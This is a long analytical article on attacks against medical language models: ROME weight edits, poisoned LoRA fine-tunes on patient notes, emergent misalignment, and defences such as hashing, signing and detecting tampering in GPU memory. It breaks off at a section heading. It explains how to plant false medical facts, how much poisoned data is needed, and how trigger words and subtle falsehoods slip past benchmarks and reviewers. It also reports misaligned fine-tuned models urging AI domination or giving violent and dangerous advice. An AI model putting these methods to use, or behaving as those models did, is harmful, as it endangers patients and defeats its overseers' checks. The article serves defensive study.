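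Teacher forcing alone adds 2 to 8 percentage points to ROME's score. Cutting off the answer after the target's last token adds far more, because it leaves any later errors unscored. Edited models often produced the target and then continued with endless repetition, irrelevant remarks or a contradiction. One model correctly answered that April Fools' Day ends at noon on "April 1st", then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

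### Are the medical figures exposed to this?

At least two of these problems could affect the figures. Han and colleagues' published formula for attack success compares tokens position by position over the length of the false answer and averages the results, so it gives partial credit and ignores anything the model writes afterwards. Partial credit is especially concerning for medical opposites such as "hypertension" and "hypotension", which differ only at the start. The article doesn't specify whether the program used teacher forcing or let the model write freely.

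If it did use teacher forcing, the effect is probably modest, because many of the false answers are only a word or two long and teacher forcing can't improve the score on the first token. The preprint's measure has a related weakness, since it compares the probabilities of two fixed answers regardless of what the model would write.

The problem with cutting off answers is harder to weigh because an attacker and a repairer want different things. Yang and colleagues wanted to correct mistakes, so they counted an answer as a failure if it started well and then went wrong. An attacker may be satisfied once a doctor has read the false dose, even if the next sentence is odd. But a model that repeats a drug's name ten times would make people suspicious, so the true success rate for an attacker probably lies between the strict and lenient scores.

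Yang and colleagues also ran a test closer to the attack, using CounterFact, a set of deliberately false statements that Meng and colleagues created to test ROME. Under the strict scoring, ROME planted these falsehoods in 83.6% of cases on Llama-2-7b-chat and 87.7% on Llama-3-8B. Success fell to 42.0% and 49.1% on reworded questions. An attacker can therefore expect an edit to work on the original wording, but it may fail about half the time when a doctor phrases the question differently. The preprint's 95.0% for paraphrases on GPT-J looks optimistic beside these results, although the facts, models and scoring all differ.

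The strict scoring also narrows the gap between rank-one edits and fine-tuning. On the questions models originally got wrong, a careful form of fine-tuning scored 61.1% on Llama-2-7b-chat, against 58.5% for ROME. On Llama-3-8B, ROME scored 69.1% and fine-tuning 56.0%. Han and colleagues' claim that their method consistently beats fine-tuning may depend on how they scored the answers and which kind of fine-tuning they compared it with.

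Han and colleagues don't explain whether they planted their 1,048 exam-related statements one at a time or all in the same model. Yang and colleagues ruined Llama-3-8B by making 1,000 ROME edits in a row. Under strict scoring, the model then gave the edited answer 0.1% of the time and got none of the unrelated questions right. A ruined model would probably have changed far more than 36.0% of its answers, so Han and colleagues likely started from a clean copy each time.

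### Does the falsehood reach other questions?

In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested malicious edits on newer models, using general facts instead of medical ones. ROME's edit success on Llama3-8B-Instruct rose from 22.0% before the edits to 99.1% afterwards. Portability, which here covers related questions such as those that use another name for the same subject, rose from 22.1% to 58.4%. After the edits, edit success and portability were 99.4% and 56.0% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 87.2% and 53.9% on Mistral-7B-Instruct.

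The planted facts carried over poorly to questions that need several steps, such as naming the head of state of a country that the model must first work out from another fact. ROME planted 100% of the individual facts in Llama3-8B-Instruct, but the model reached the answer that followed from them in only 21.0% of cases, up from 15.6% before the edits. A falsehood about a drug's maximum dose might likewise fail to affect a calculation of how many tablets to dispense.

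More plausible edits seemed to have more effect on questions with several steps. When Mao and colleagues edited in real changes over time, such as a new office holder, the figure for these questions was 45.6%. They suggest that an edit works better when it resembles a real update, which would be a problem in medicine, where a false guideline change can look ordinary. But the comparison isn't fair, because the questions about real changes were probably easier. About 76% of them needed only two steps, compared with 38% of the questions about invented facts.

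Mao and colleagues also found that common-sense falsehoods were easier to plant than errors about specialised subjects, and spread better to related questions. Many medical facts are specialised, so scores from tests on general knowledge may overstate how well a medical falsehood would spread.

### Edited models can return to the old answer

Even after a successful edit, a model may still be able to give the true answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. In their main example, an edited model names the new US president when the prompt is "The President of the United States is", but goes back to the old answer if the prompt begins with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

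On Llama3-8B-Instruct, ROME scored 100% on the ordinary test of edit success. But when opening text was added, the model returned to the old answer in 55.0% of cases if the text was a Wikipedia summary about that answer, 61.7% if it repeated the answer, and 38.4% if it was a question containing the answer.

Xie and colleagues built the test from cases in which a model edited with ROME or one of two other methods had already returned to the old answer, so these percentages don't measure how often edits fail in general. The results do show that the weakness exists and that better editing methods don't necessarily remove it. AlphaEdit, for example, did worse than ROME with a Wikipedia summary, at 72.5%.

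This seems to happen because the edit changes only one of the model's routes to the answer. The added text weakens the new fact in the early layers, at the end of the subject's name. In later layers, certain attention heads (units that work in parallel within an attention layer) bring the old answer to the end of the prompt. When Xie and colleagues switched off the most important of these heads, the average probability of the old answer fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, and the new answer's rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. The old answer was still more likely, so these heads explain only part of the effect. This fits Hase and colleagues' finding that an edit can work without removing the fact from other places where the model stores it.

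If medical edits behave in the same way, an ordinary clinical prompt could sometimes undo them, for example when a patient's notes mention hyperglycemia several times before the doctor asks what insulin treats. This would protect some patients, but it would also make the attack harder to find. A tester who asks "Is the limit for acetaminophen 4,000 mg?" has put the true answer into the prompt, and may get a correct reply from a model that gives other users the false one.

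### Does the rest of the model stay intact?

Han and colleagues base this claim mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives each token, so lower is better. In the preprint, GPT-J's perplexity on medical text was 7.82 both before and after the attack, and the journal article reports no change for the newer models either.

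The perplexity result rules out general damage, but small changes barely affect perplexity. If an edit made one token in every 20,000 a thousand times less likely, a perplexity of 7.82 would rise only to about 7.823. Perplexity also doesn't test the "other biomedical tasks" that the paper's abstract describes as unaffected.

Locality should be more sensitive, but the usual ways of measuring it are also flawed. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, point out that many tests compare the edited model's answer with a reference answer from a dataset, when they should compare it with the same model's answer before the edit. They found that the unedited Llama3-8B-Instruct agreed with the reference answer on only about 33% of 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a popular dataset for measuring locality. Even on the questions where it disagreed,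 teacher forcing counted 37.6% of the tokens as correct.

A test like this can miss many changes in a model's output. Liu and colleagues used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to the same model, then asked it ZsRE questions unrelated to the edits. The model's most probable next token was the same as before on only 43.6% of the questions, even though teacher-forced accuracy rose from 38.5% to 43.4%. On a set based on CounterFact, the most probable token changed on 23.2% of the questions, while a standard score fell only from 89.3% to 87.7%.

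A different first token may only mean that the answer begins with "It" instead of "The", so these figures overstate the harm. A single edit should also disturb a model much less than 2,000 edits. The critique still matters for the medical paper, because Han and colleagues calculate locality the same way as attack success, by matching tokens against a target. If the targets were reference answers, a model could score well even if many of its outputs had changed.

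Mao and colleagues provide the most direct challenge. In their test, ROME's locality was 41.7% on Llama3-8B-Instruct, 41.5% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 50.3% on Mistral-7B-Instruct. This means that more than half of the Llama model's answers that should have stayed the same changed. The problem with reference answers doesn't seem to explain this. An older method that barely altered the Llama model scored 95.8% on the same test, which suggests that the test compared answers with the unedited model's.

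Broad benchmarks showed almost none of this damage. After five edits in a row that planted misinformation in Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mao and colleagues found these average scores:

| Benchmark | Before | After ROME edits |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.2% | 61.1% |
| NaturalQuestions (general knowledge) | 33.0% | 31.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| NLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 85.2% | 83.9% |

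(The mathematics score is surprisingly high for a model of this size, but the comparison before and after still holds if they scored both in the same way.)

Other researchers got much better locality from ROME. Xie and colleagues report 83% to 85% on the same Llama model, and Yang and colleagues describe only minor side effects from single edits. The most likely reason for the difference is that the researchers used different test questions. Yang and colleagues used questions unrelated to the edit, such as when a clock tower in London was built. Mao and colleagues took some of their questions from RippleEdits, a dataset designed to study how an edit affects related facts. Questions about the same subject often share a key, so tests like these should detect more damage. None of these studies directly compared related and unrelated questions on medical facts, so this explanation is still a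 guess.

If this is right, Han and colleagues are correct that an edited model can pass a standard acceptance test, but wrong to suggest that only the chosen fact has changed. For example, if a hospital exam had 1,000 questions, five of them about insulin, an edit that spoiled all five answers would lower the total score by only half a percentage point. The hospital would see a normal result, while a patient on insulin would face several false answers instead of one. The wider damage would also make the attack easier to spot for anyone who asks the model about that drug in detail.

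### Larger models and real clinics

Han and colleagues acknowledge that their results, from models with under 10 billion parameters, may not apply to larger models or other designs. Xie and colleagues provide some evidence from a slightly larger model. They also edited Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 14 billion parameters, and traced the return of old answers to the same kind of attention heads. But the facts they edited weren't medical, and the model is still far smaller than the full version of DeepSeek that some Chinese hospitals run.

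Mao and colleagues report high success rates on GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step before answering. But they put the false facts in the text these two models read and left the weights unchanged, so the figures are not evidence about editing the weights of such models. A reasoning model with an edited matrix might repeat the falsehood at every step, or it might produce the true fact along the way and correct its answer. The low scores on multi-step questions make the second outcome plausible for some edits, but those scores come from ordinary models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

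The facts are also artificial. A language model wrote most of them, and many replace a word with its opposite. A claim that insulin treats low blood sugar would alarm any doctor, so a high success rate on such facts is weak evidence that the attack could deceive one. A real attacker would more likely choose a subtler error, such as a slightly raised dose or a preference for one drug over an equally common alternative. Han and colleagues include a few examples of this kind, including the claim about beta-blockers, but they don't report separate success rates for them.

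The researchers did not test the edited models in clinical use. Their prompts were short sentences and exam questions, and the tests involved no patient records, hospital software or doctors making decisions. The attack success rate measures how often the model gives a false answer. The share of patients who would receive the wrong treatment could be much lower.

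## Can a small fine-tune do the same, and does the harm stay within medicine?

The editing experiments used short sentences and exam questions. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, instead fine-tuned models on notes about real patients. A thousand notes were enough to train harmful behaviour that applied to most patients. Other researchers have found that a model trained on bad medical advice can start giving harmful answers on subjects unrelated to medicine.

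### Harmful habits trained from patient notes

Yang, Jin and colleagues took 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital, and had GPT-4 summarise them. GPT-4 then wrote a normal and a malicious answer to each of three questions about each patient. The malicious answers advised against a COVID-19 vaccine and gave the patient's condition as the reason, prescribed ibuprofen with warfarin whatever the illness, or added ultrasound, X-ray, CT and MRI scans to the list of tests. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. The researchers trained on 1,000 notes and tested on the other 200.

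The attacks used LoRA adapters on six open models, and Microsoft's Azure fine-tuning service on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. An attacker therefore doesn't need a copy of the weights to train a harmful version of a commercial model, but would still have to get a hospital to use that version.

The table gives results for five of the eight models. Each cell shows the share of test patients after training on the normal answers, then after training on the malicious ones.

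| Model | Vaccine recommended | Dangerous drug pair recommended | Ultrasound recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 49.5% → 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 19.9% → 77.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 36.3% → 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | 95.0% → 1.5% | 1.5% → 91.0% | 23.9% → 90.6% |
| PMC-Llama-13B (medical) | 88.6% → 2.5% | 1.5% → 74.1% | 23.9% → 84.6% |

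Normal training is the right comparison because the unmodified models' recommendations varied widely. Llama-2-70B, for instance, recommended the vaccine to only 8.0% of patients before normal training and 86.6% after.

The attacked models behaved similarly on 200 patient summaries from published case reports, so they had not merely memorised one hospital's notes. They also wrote plausible reasons for their advice. Some of that advice was dangerous in ways the attackers hadn't specified, such as recommending MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

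However, the test questions used the same wording as the training questions. When GPT-4o reworded the prompts, attack success fell by an average of 43% on the fine-tuned GPT-4o and 17% on Llama-3.3-70B. An attacker can mostly avoid this by also training on reworded prompts, which reduced the drop to 10% on GPT-4o and eliminated it on Llama.

This fine-tune needs little data and only one graphics card, but it changes many weights. The adapters had a rank of 64 and covered every linear layer. In Llama-2-7B that comes to about 160 million trained numbers, or 2.4% of the model's size, while a ROME edit to the same model needs only about 15,000.

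### How much poisoned data the attack needs

The share of poisoned examples matters when an attacker slips false records into another group's data, because only someone who controls the fine-tuning can make every example malicious. Yang, Jin and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often as this share rose on all three tasks. The success rate levelled off for CT scans and X-rays once around 75% of the examples (about 750 of 1,000) were poisoned, but kept rising for vaccines and ultrasound.

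Abtahi and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 examples can be enough, but an attacker who wants consistently harmful advice in long, varied answers may therefore need more. A smaller share of harmful answers can still do damage, since a model that recommends a dangerous pair of drugs to one patient in ten is already unsafe.

### Why the benchmarks looked normal

Yang, Jin and colleagues tested the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on three standard sets of medical questions and concluded that malicious training caused little or no loss of ability.

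| Training task | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 81.9% → 78.9% | 73.6% → 69.9% | 64.3% → 62.3% |
| Drugs | 80.8% → 80.2% | 73.1% → 71.7% | 67.7% → 61.2% |
| Diagnostic tests | 80.2% → 81.5% | 72.4% → 72.7% | 61.6% → 64.3% |

Two of the drops are probably real. The vaccine model lost 3.7 points on MedMCQA and the drug model lost 6.5 on PubMedQA, both more than three times the standard error of the difference. But a hospital would notice them only if it had a cleanly trained copy for comparison. An accuracy of 61.2% looks ordinary by itself, especially since one of the clean models scored 61.6%.

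Checking the answers with another model, GPT-4, didn't help either, as its accuracy at telling malicious from clean responses was below 1%. Guessing would get about half right in an evenly mixed test, so GPT-4 probably missed nearly all the malicious answers. The result is hard to interpret because the article's list of prompts doesn't include the one for this test. It is still plausible, because a single recommendation for an unnecessary scan doesn't look malicious when it comes with a reasonable explanation, and the pattern only appears across many patients.

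### Larger weights, and a puzzling remedy

The attack left a trace in the weights. Yang, Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B on data that was 0%, 50% or 100% poisoned and recorded the largest absolute value in each adapter matrix. These values tended to rise with the share of poisoned data, more clearly in the *B* matrices than in the *A* matrices. The researchers acknowledge that without a baseline, nobody can tell whether one model's weights are unusually large.

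They also tried to weaken the attack by shrinking the adapter's weights with the formula

x′ = x(1 − αe⁻ˣ),

where *x* is a weight and α is a small scaling factor. The best result was on X-rays, where attack success fell from 100% to 72%. It was less effective on the tasks where the attack was strongest.

Even this result is hard to explain with the printed formula. Adapter weights are usually far below 1, so e⁻ˣ is close to 1 and the formula shrinks nearly every weight by the same tiny proportion. At the largest factors tested, 0.008 for *A* and 0.016 for *B*, the product *BA* would shrink by only about 2.4%. Such a small change seems unlikely to protect more than a quarter of the patients. The software may have used a different formula, and someone should repeat the test before a hospital relies on it.

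### When the harm spreads to other subjects

These tests show that the models could still answer medical questions, but not whether they had become harmful outside medicine. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that harm can spread beyond the training task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw, with no explanation. The model then gave harmful answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans, and others gave violent advice.

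Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in ways that conflict with human intentions or values, and "emergent" means that the broad change was not part of the training task. Training on secure code didn't cause it, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The researchers suggest that the model learns from the intent implied by the training answers as well as from their content.

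Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Betley and colleagues report that this raised the misalignment rate to as much as 40% and produced the effect in chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. A hospital model small enough to run on a laptop could therefore be affected. *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* (2025) describes a separate replication that used dangerous medical advice in small open models.

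A single rank-one LoRA adapter is enough to cause the effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, mainly with risky financial advice, and found similar trends with bad medical advice.

Most of these studies have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) sets out the usual rule, which counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence.

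Researchers at OpenAI found that the harm also spread beyond health advice in a much larger model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 health questions with wrong answers, and did the same for seven other subjects, including law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

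Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on absurd ones, such as advice never to see a doctor. The scoring may explain part of this gap, because it treated absurd replies as incoherent. Even so, an attacker who keeps the advice believable to get it past a reviewer shouldn't expect the harm to stay within medicine.

Language models wrote nearly all of this training data. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on incorrect answers written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model was also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. An accidental batch of poor medical records may therefore be less dangerous than a dataset designed to mislead.

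### A shared direction inside the model

A rank-one adapter has the same form as a ROME edit, a column *b* times a row *a*ᵀ. For an input *x*, it adds *b* times the number *aᵀx* to the matrix's output. ROME calculates the row so that the edit changes the output little for ordinary keys. Fine-tuning adjusts both vectors to fit thousands of examples of bad advice, and nothing in those examples requires *aᵀx* to be small when the question is about money. If *b* makes harmful advice more likely in general, the adapter will affect other subjects too.

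Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) propose that different harmful fine-tunes push a model's activations, the vectors that pass between its layers, in a similar direction. If *d* is a vector of length 1 in that direction and *h* is an activation, then

h′ = h − (dᵀh)d

removes the part of *h* that points along *d* and leaves the rest unchanged. If the harmful behaviour depends on that direction, removing it should make the model's answers safer.

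Wang and colleagues tested a similar idea in GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation using a few of 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They ranked the features by how much their activity rose after harmful fine-tuning, then added the directions of the top 1,000 to the original model's activations to see which ones caused misalignment.

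Ten features had the strongest effects. The researchers named the most important one "toxic persona", after the kind of text that activated it. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the harmful models. The feature was active in every misaligned model they examined.

This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the direction and observed the effect. It doesn't prove that fine-tuning works only through this feature, since the other nine could also raise or lower misalignment.

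The evidence about how the direction forms is less consistent. Turner and colleagues reported a sudden turn in the adapter's vectors as misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues saw one such turn, about 200 steps into the first round of harmful training, but none in later rounds. They concluded that signals like this don't reliably track a model's behaviour.

### Why harm confined to medicine is harder to train

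An attacker who wants a model to give harmful advice only about medicine may find it easier to make the model harmful in general. Soligo and colleagues, cited in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment limited to one task. One likely reason is that a narrowly misaligned model must detect when the subject is medical as well as give harmful answers, and training on medical examples alone never rewards that detection.

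In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one fine-tuning task to look for a narrower solution. They found no strong runs that fitted the harmful data equally well while keeping the model better aligned elsewhere. This supports the claim only modestly, because their schedules may have missed a narrow solution.

Besides changing the learning schedule, an attacker could add good answers on other subjects to the training data, or tie the harm to a trigger. Betley and colleagues showed that a model can be fine-tuned so that it is misaligned only when the user's message contains a particular word. An attacker may therefore be able to hide harm that would spread by default.

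### Disputes over how broad the effect is

A model trained on bad medical advice will give more bad medical advice. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) count misalignment as emergent only when both the question and the harmful content fall outside the training subject, which excludes this case. Some earlier tests were less strict. Health questions made up 22.7% of Wang and colleagues' 44 test prompts, so part of the health-trained model's score could reflect what it was taught directly.

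Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, also object to the usual scoring, arguing that only a general change in the model's character should count. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on ordinary datasets and read the answers that the judge had marked as misaligned. A model trained on fiction had answered a serious question about scuba diving in the style of a strange story, and another had just got a fact about electricity wrong. Giving the judge stricter instructions removed many of these cases. A commenter on the post adds that some of Turner and colleagues' models may misbehave on only a few questions, which an average rate would hide.

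Domingues and colleagues tried to fix these problems with 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They applied 13 harmful datasets to eight open models, removed test items on the training subject, and scored each behaviour by dividing the rise in its rate by the largest rise possible. If a model misbehaved 20% of the time before training and 60% afterwards, the score would be (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5.

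The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts scored close to zero, so the test questions alone don't explain the effect. Some of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, because the model also dropped 6.7 points on general benchmarks.

The two newest models were the least affected, but neither is clearly safe. Gemma-4-31B averaged only 0.079 but scored 0.425 for deception. Because of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design, the adapters changed the attention parts of only 16 of its 64 layers, so a different adapter might have had more effect. Model size had no clear effect in this group, although Betley and colleagues had found more misalignment in more capable models, with about 50% for GPT-4.1. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once. Their averages also cover all 13 datasets, so they don't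 show how much harm comes from medical advice.

Their results support the broad claim but cast doubt on the usual way of measuring it. A model's rate on the standard eight questions correlated strongly (0.84) with its overall change in behaviour. Yet 68% of pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions even though discrimination had risen by 0.18.

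It is also uncertain how easily the damage can be undone. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Rao and colleagues at first saw recovery after just 40 safe examples, but the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and further harmful training could misalign the model again. A hospital therefore can't be sure that a short round of clean training will repair a suspect model.

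Zhang and colleagues could also predict which questions would draw worse answers after the harmful training, using the model's activations on those questions beforehand. This fits the view that harm spreads unevenly, following similarities already present in the model.

### Telling a false fact from a harmful disposition

A single-fact edit and a harmful fine-tune have different effects even when they change the same number of weights, so a defender can't tell from that number which one an attacker has made. The edit links one subject to a false answer, and any damage is likely to be greatest on questions about that subject. Training on varied bad advice can give the model a general tendency to answer harmfully, including in unrelated conversations.

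A tester can find a false fact only by asking about the right drug or disease, and may need to try several names and wordings for it. Questions about money or crime will probably get normal answers. A disposition to give harmful advice is easier to find because the tester doesn't have to guess the subject, so harmful answers outside medicine can serve as a warning sign. But the tester must ask open questions repeatedly, because most answers look normal even at a misalignment rate of 40%.

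Standard safety tests can also miss a harmful disposition, because they usually check whether a model refuses harmful requests. Betley and colleagues' models typically still refused such requests, and Rao and colleagues found no strong signal on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of them. The harm appeared when users asked innocent questions.

A hospital that runs its own model can also examine the model's activations. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, even on a single prompt. To use this method, the hospital would need a similar feature for its own model and a trusted copy for comparison. The method would probably miss an edit that teaches the model one false dose, because such an edit doesn't have to make the model harmful in general.

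The vaccine, drug and scan attacks may fall between these cases. Each trains a behaviour that applies to many patients, but a model could learn to add warfarin and ibuprofen to every list without becoming harmful elsewhere. Harm from the vaccine attack seems more likely to spread, because its training answers contain medical reasons invented to mislead the patient. Yang, Jin and colleagues tested only medical tasks, so there is no direct evidence for either possibility.

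## Can a deployer verify the weights, on disk and in memory?

A hospital can detect any change to its model file by comparing the file with the publisher's original. This works even if the changed model still does well on exams, and the hospital doesn't have to guess which drug an attacker chose. But the hospital needs an original it can trust, and the comparison covers only the file on disk. Someone can still change the weights after the machine has loaded them into memory.

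### How a hash reveals one changed weight

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, one of the most common, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that matches a given hash.

SHA-256 reads the file in 64-byte blocks and mixes each one into a running 256-bit state over 64 rounds of additions, rotations and logical operations. A one-bit change in a block spreads through the state during those rounds, and every later block builds on the altered state, so about half of the final 256 bits change. For example, "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit in the standard encoding, but the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" with 185f8db3.

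Adding up all the weights would be a much weaker check than a SHA-256 hash. An attacker could keep the sum unchanged by offsetting an increase in one weight with a decrease in another, but no similar trick is known for SHA-256.

The size of an edit therefore doesn't affect whether the hash detects it. A ROME edit alters almost every entry in one matrix, but altering a single entry would change the hash just as completely. The check is also quick. Llama-3-8B takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a machine that hashes one gigabyte per second needs about 16 seconds. The full DeepSeek model would take about 11 minutes at one byte per weight.

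### Signing and checking a model

If a hub lists the hash beside the model, an intruder who replaces the model can replace the hash too. A digital signature solves this problem. The publisher signs the model with a secret private key and shares a public key that anyone can use to check the signature. An intruder without the private key can't produce a valid signature.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for signing models. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. A check has five steps:

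1. The publisher's software hashes every file in the model and writes the hashes into a list, called a manifest.
2. The software signs the manifest with the private key and saves the signature in a separate file.
3. The hospital downloads the model and the signature, and gets the publisher's public key or confirmed identity from a source it trusts.
4. The hospital's software checks the signature on the manifest.
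5. The software hashes each downloaded file again and compares the results with the manifest.

If someone has altered a weight, step 5 fails. If they have also rewritten the manifest to match, step 4 fails.

The manifest can include files other than the weights, such as settings and the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Network Security Magazine's *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a flaw that let a web page take over a locally run model server and change its chat template, which formats a conversation before it reaches the model. An attacker could use the template to add hidden instructions without changing the hash of the weights. Nobody had reported a real attack of this kind by late August 2026.

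Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong. The hospital has to tell the software which signer it expects, because a valid signature shows only that the holder of a particular key or account signed the files. The format also accepts certificates that signers issue to themselves. The makers of PoisonGPT could have signed their model as "EleuterAI", a misspelling of EleutherAI, and the signature would have passed.

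### Han and colleagues' proposal

Han and colleagues suggest hashing all or some of the original weights from the official model hub and comparing the result with the hash of a third-party copy. They also want an immutable record of every fine-tune or update, with rules for approving each change. They admit that nobody has extensively validated these measures in large-scale practical use. Tracking the hashes would take a dedicated system, which they expect to be a challenge for regulators.

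Software distributors have relied on hashing for decades, so the mathematics doesn't need to be validated for this use. But whether hospitals and vendors would keep the hash records up to date and act on a mismatch is untested.

Hashing only some of the weights seems a bad idea. Hase and colleagues found that ROME edits worked at nearly every layer they tried, so an attacker who knew which layers the hospital checked could edit another one. Hashing all the weights takes seconds or minutes, so checking only some would save very little time.

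### Signing in practice, 2025–2026

The tools for signing models are ready, but publishers have only begun to use them. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of OpenSSF's signing software in April 2025. Nvidia has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that by July the developers had also built signing into Kaggle, Google's hub. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) advises model producers and users separately and sets out levels of maturity for adoption.

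OpenSSF doesn't name Hugging Face, the largest hub, among its examples, so a hospital that downloads a model there shouldn't assume the model is signed. Without a signature, the hospital can compare the model's hash with that of a copy from another source, but this gives less assurance because both copies may come from the same altered file.

A signature also contains little information about how the publisher made the model. The developer ralphbean, in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, distinguishes a signature from a provenance record, which describes how someone built the model, and from a bill of materials, which lists what went into it, including training data, base models and other software. G7 guidance sorts the contents of an AI bill of materials into seven clusters, including models, datasets, infrastructure and security properties (Cyber Security News, 2026). OpenSSF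 plans to add details such as training data sources and model version to its signature format.

These records would help a hospital trace a harmful model to its source, but they wouldn't by themselves show that the model was harmful. A vendor could accurately record that it fine-tuned a model on answers about discharge notes even if those answers were the malicious ones that Yang, Jin and colleagues used.

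### What a matching hash does not prove

A match proves only that the downloaded file is the same as the reference copy. If someone altered the reference copy before it was signed, every hospital that checks its download will get a match and run the altered model. The developer's staff could do this, and so could anyone who stole the private key.

Attackers can also target the host of the reference copy. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved about 700 AI agents, according to The Pulse of NH's *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents*. It left no known changes to public models, but an intruder with enough access could change both a model and its listed hash. A signature would still protect users if the publisher keeps the private key elsewhere.

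A more common problem is that the hospital's version has no original to match, because someone has fine-tuned, merged or quantised the model. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. Quantising stores each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, which rounds nearly every number in the file. Each process produces a new hash. A hash doesn't measure how far apart two files are, so it can't show whether the weights were only rounded or also edited to double the acetaminophen dose the model recommends.

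A hospital can partly work around this. It can download a signed original and quantise it on its own machine. It can ask the vendor of a medical version to sign that version, but it then has to trust the vendor instead of the original developer. If the vendor supplies its changes as a separate LoRA adapter, the hospital can verify the base model and only has to take the adapter on trust, although the attack may be in the adapter.

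The hospital can also hash its final version on the day it finishes testing. Any later change to the file will change the hash, so this protects against later tampering by an intruder or a contractor. The hash won't reveal a falsehood that was already in the weights.

### Editing the weights after loading

To run a model, the server copies its weights from disk into the memory of one or more graphics processors (GPUs). If someone changes the copy in memory, the file on disk keeps its correct hash and its valid signature.

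In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) used ROME in a malicious Python module to rewrite a model's weights in GPU memory. They argue that most security tools miss such an edit because those tools monitor the main processor. Their sensor links each program that runs on the GPU to the Python code that launched it, and they are working on detecting the weight changes directly. They work for Stealthium, which sells the sensor, so their claim that it catches the attack needs an independent test. The attack itself is plausible, because ROME is ordinary code that already works by changing a matrix in memory.

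That attacker already has code running beside the model. Eclypsium, a security company, demonstrated an attack through the server's supporting hardware. In one test, an altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to the hospital, CNN reported on 29 October 2026 in a story that Scripps News carried. In another, the researchers greatly raised the probability that a model gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

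The attack depends on two small computers that many servers contain. A baseboard management controller lets administrators manage the server remotely, even when its main system is off. A data processing unit (DPU) handles networking and other support work, and can often read and write the server's memory without going through the main processor (direct memory access). According to CNN, the attacker generally needs to be on a network that reaches one of these computers, and certain security settings have to be off. The change then takes less than a minute, and the user notices nothing.

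### How much weight to give the Eclypsium demonstration

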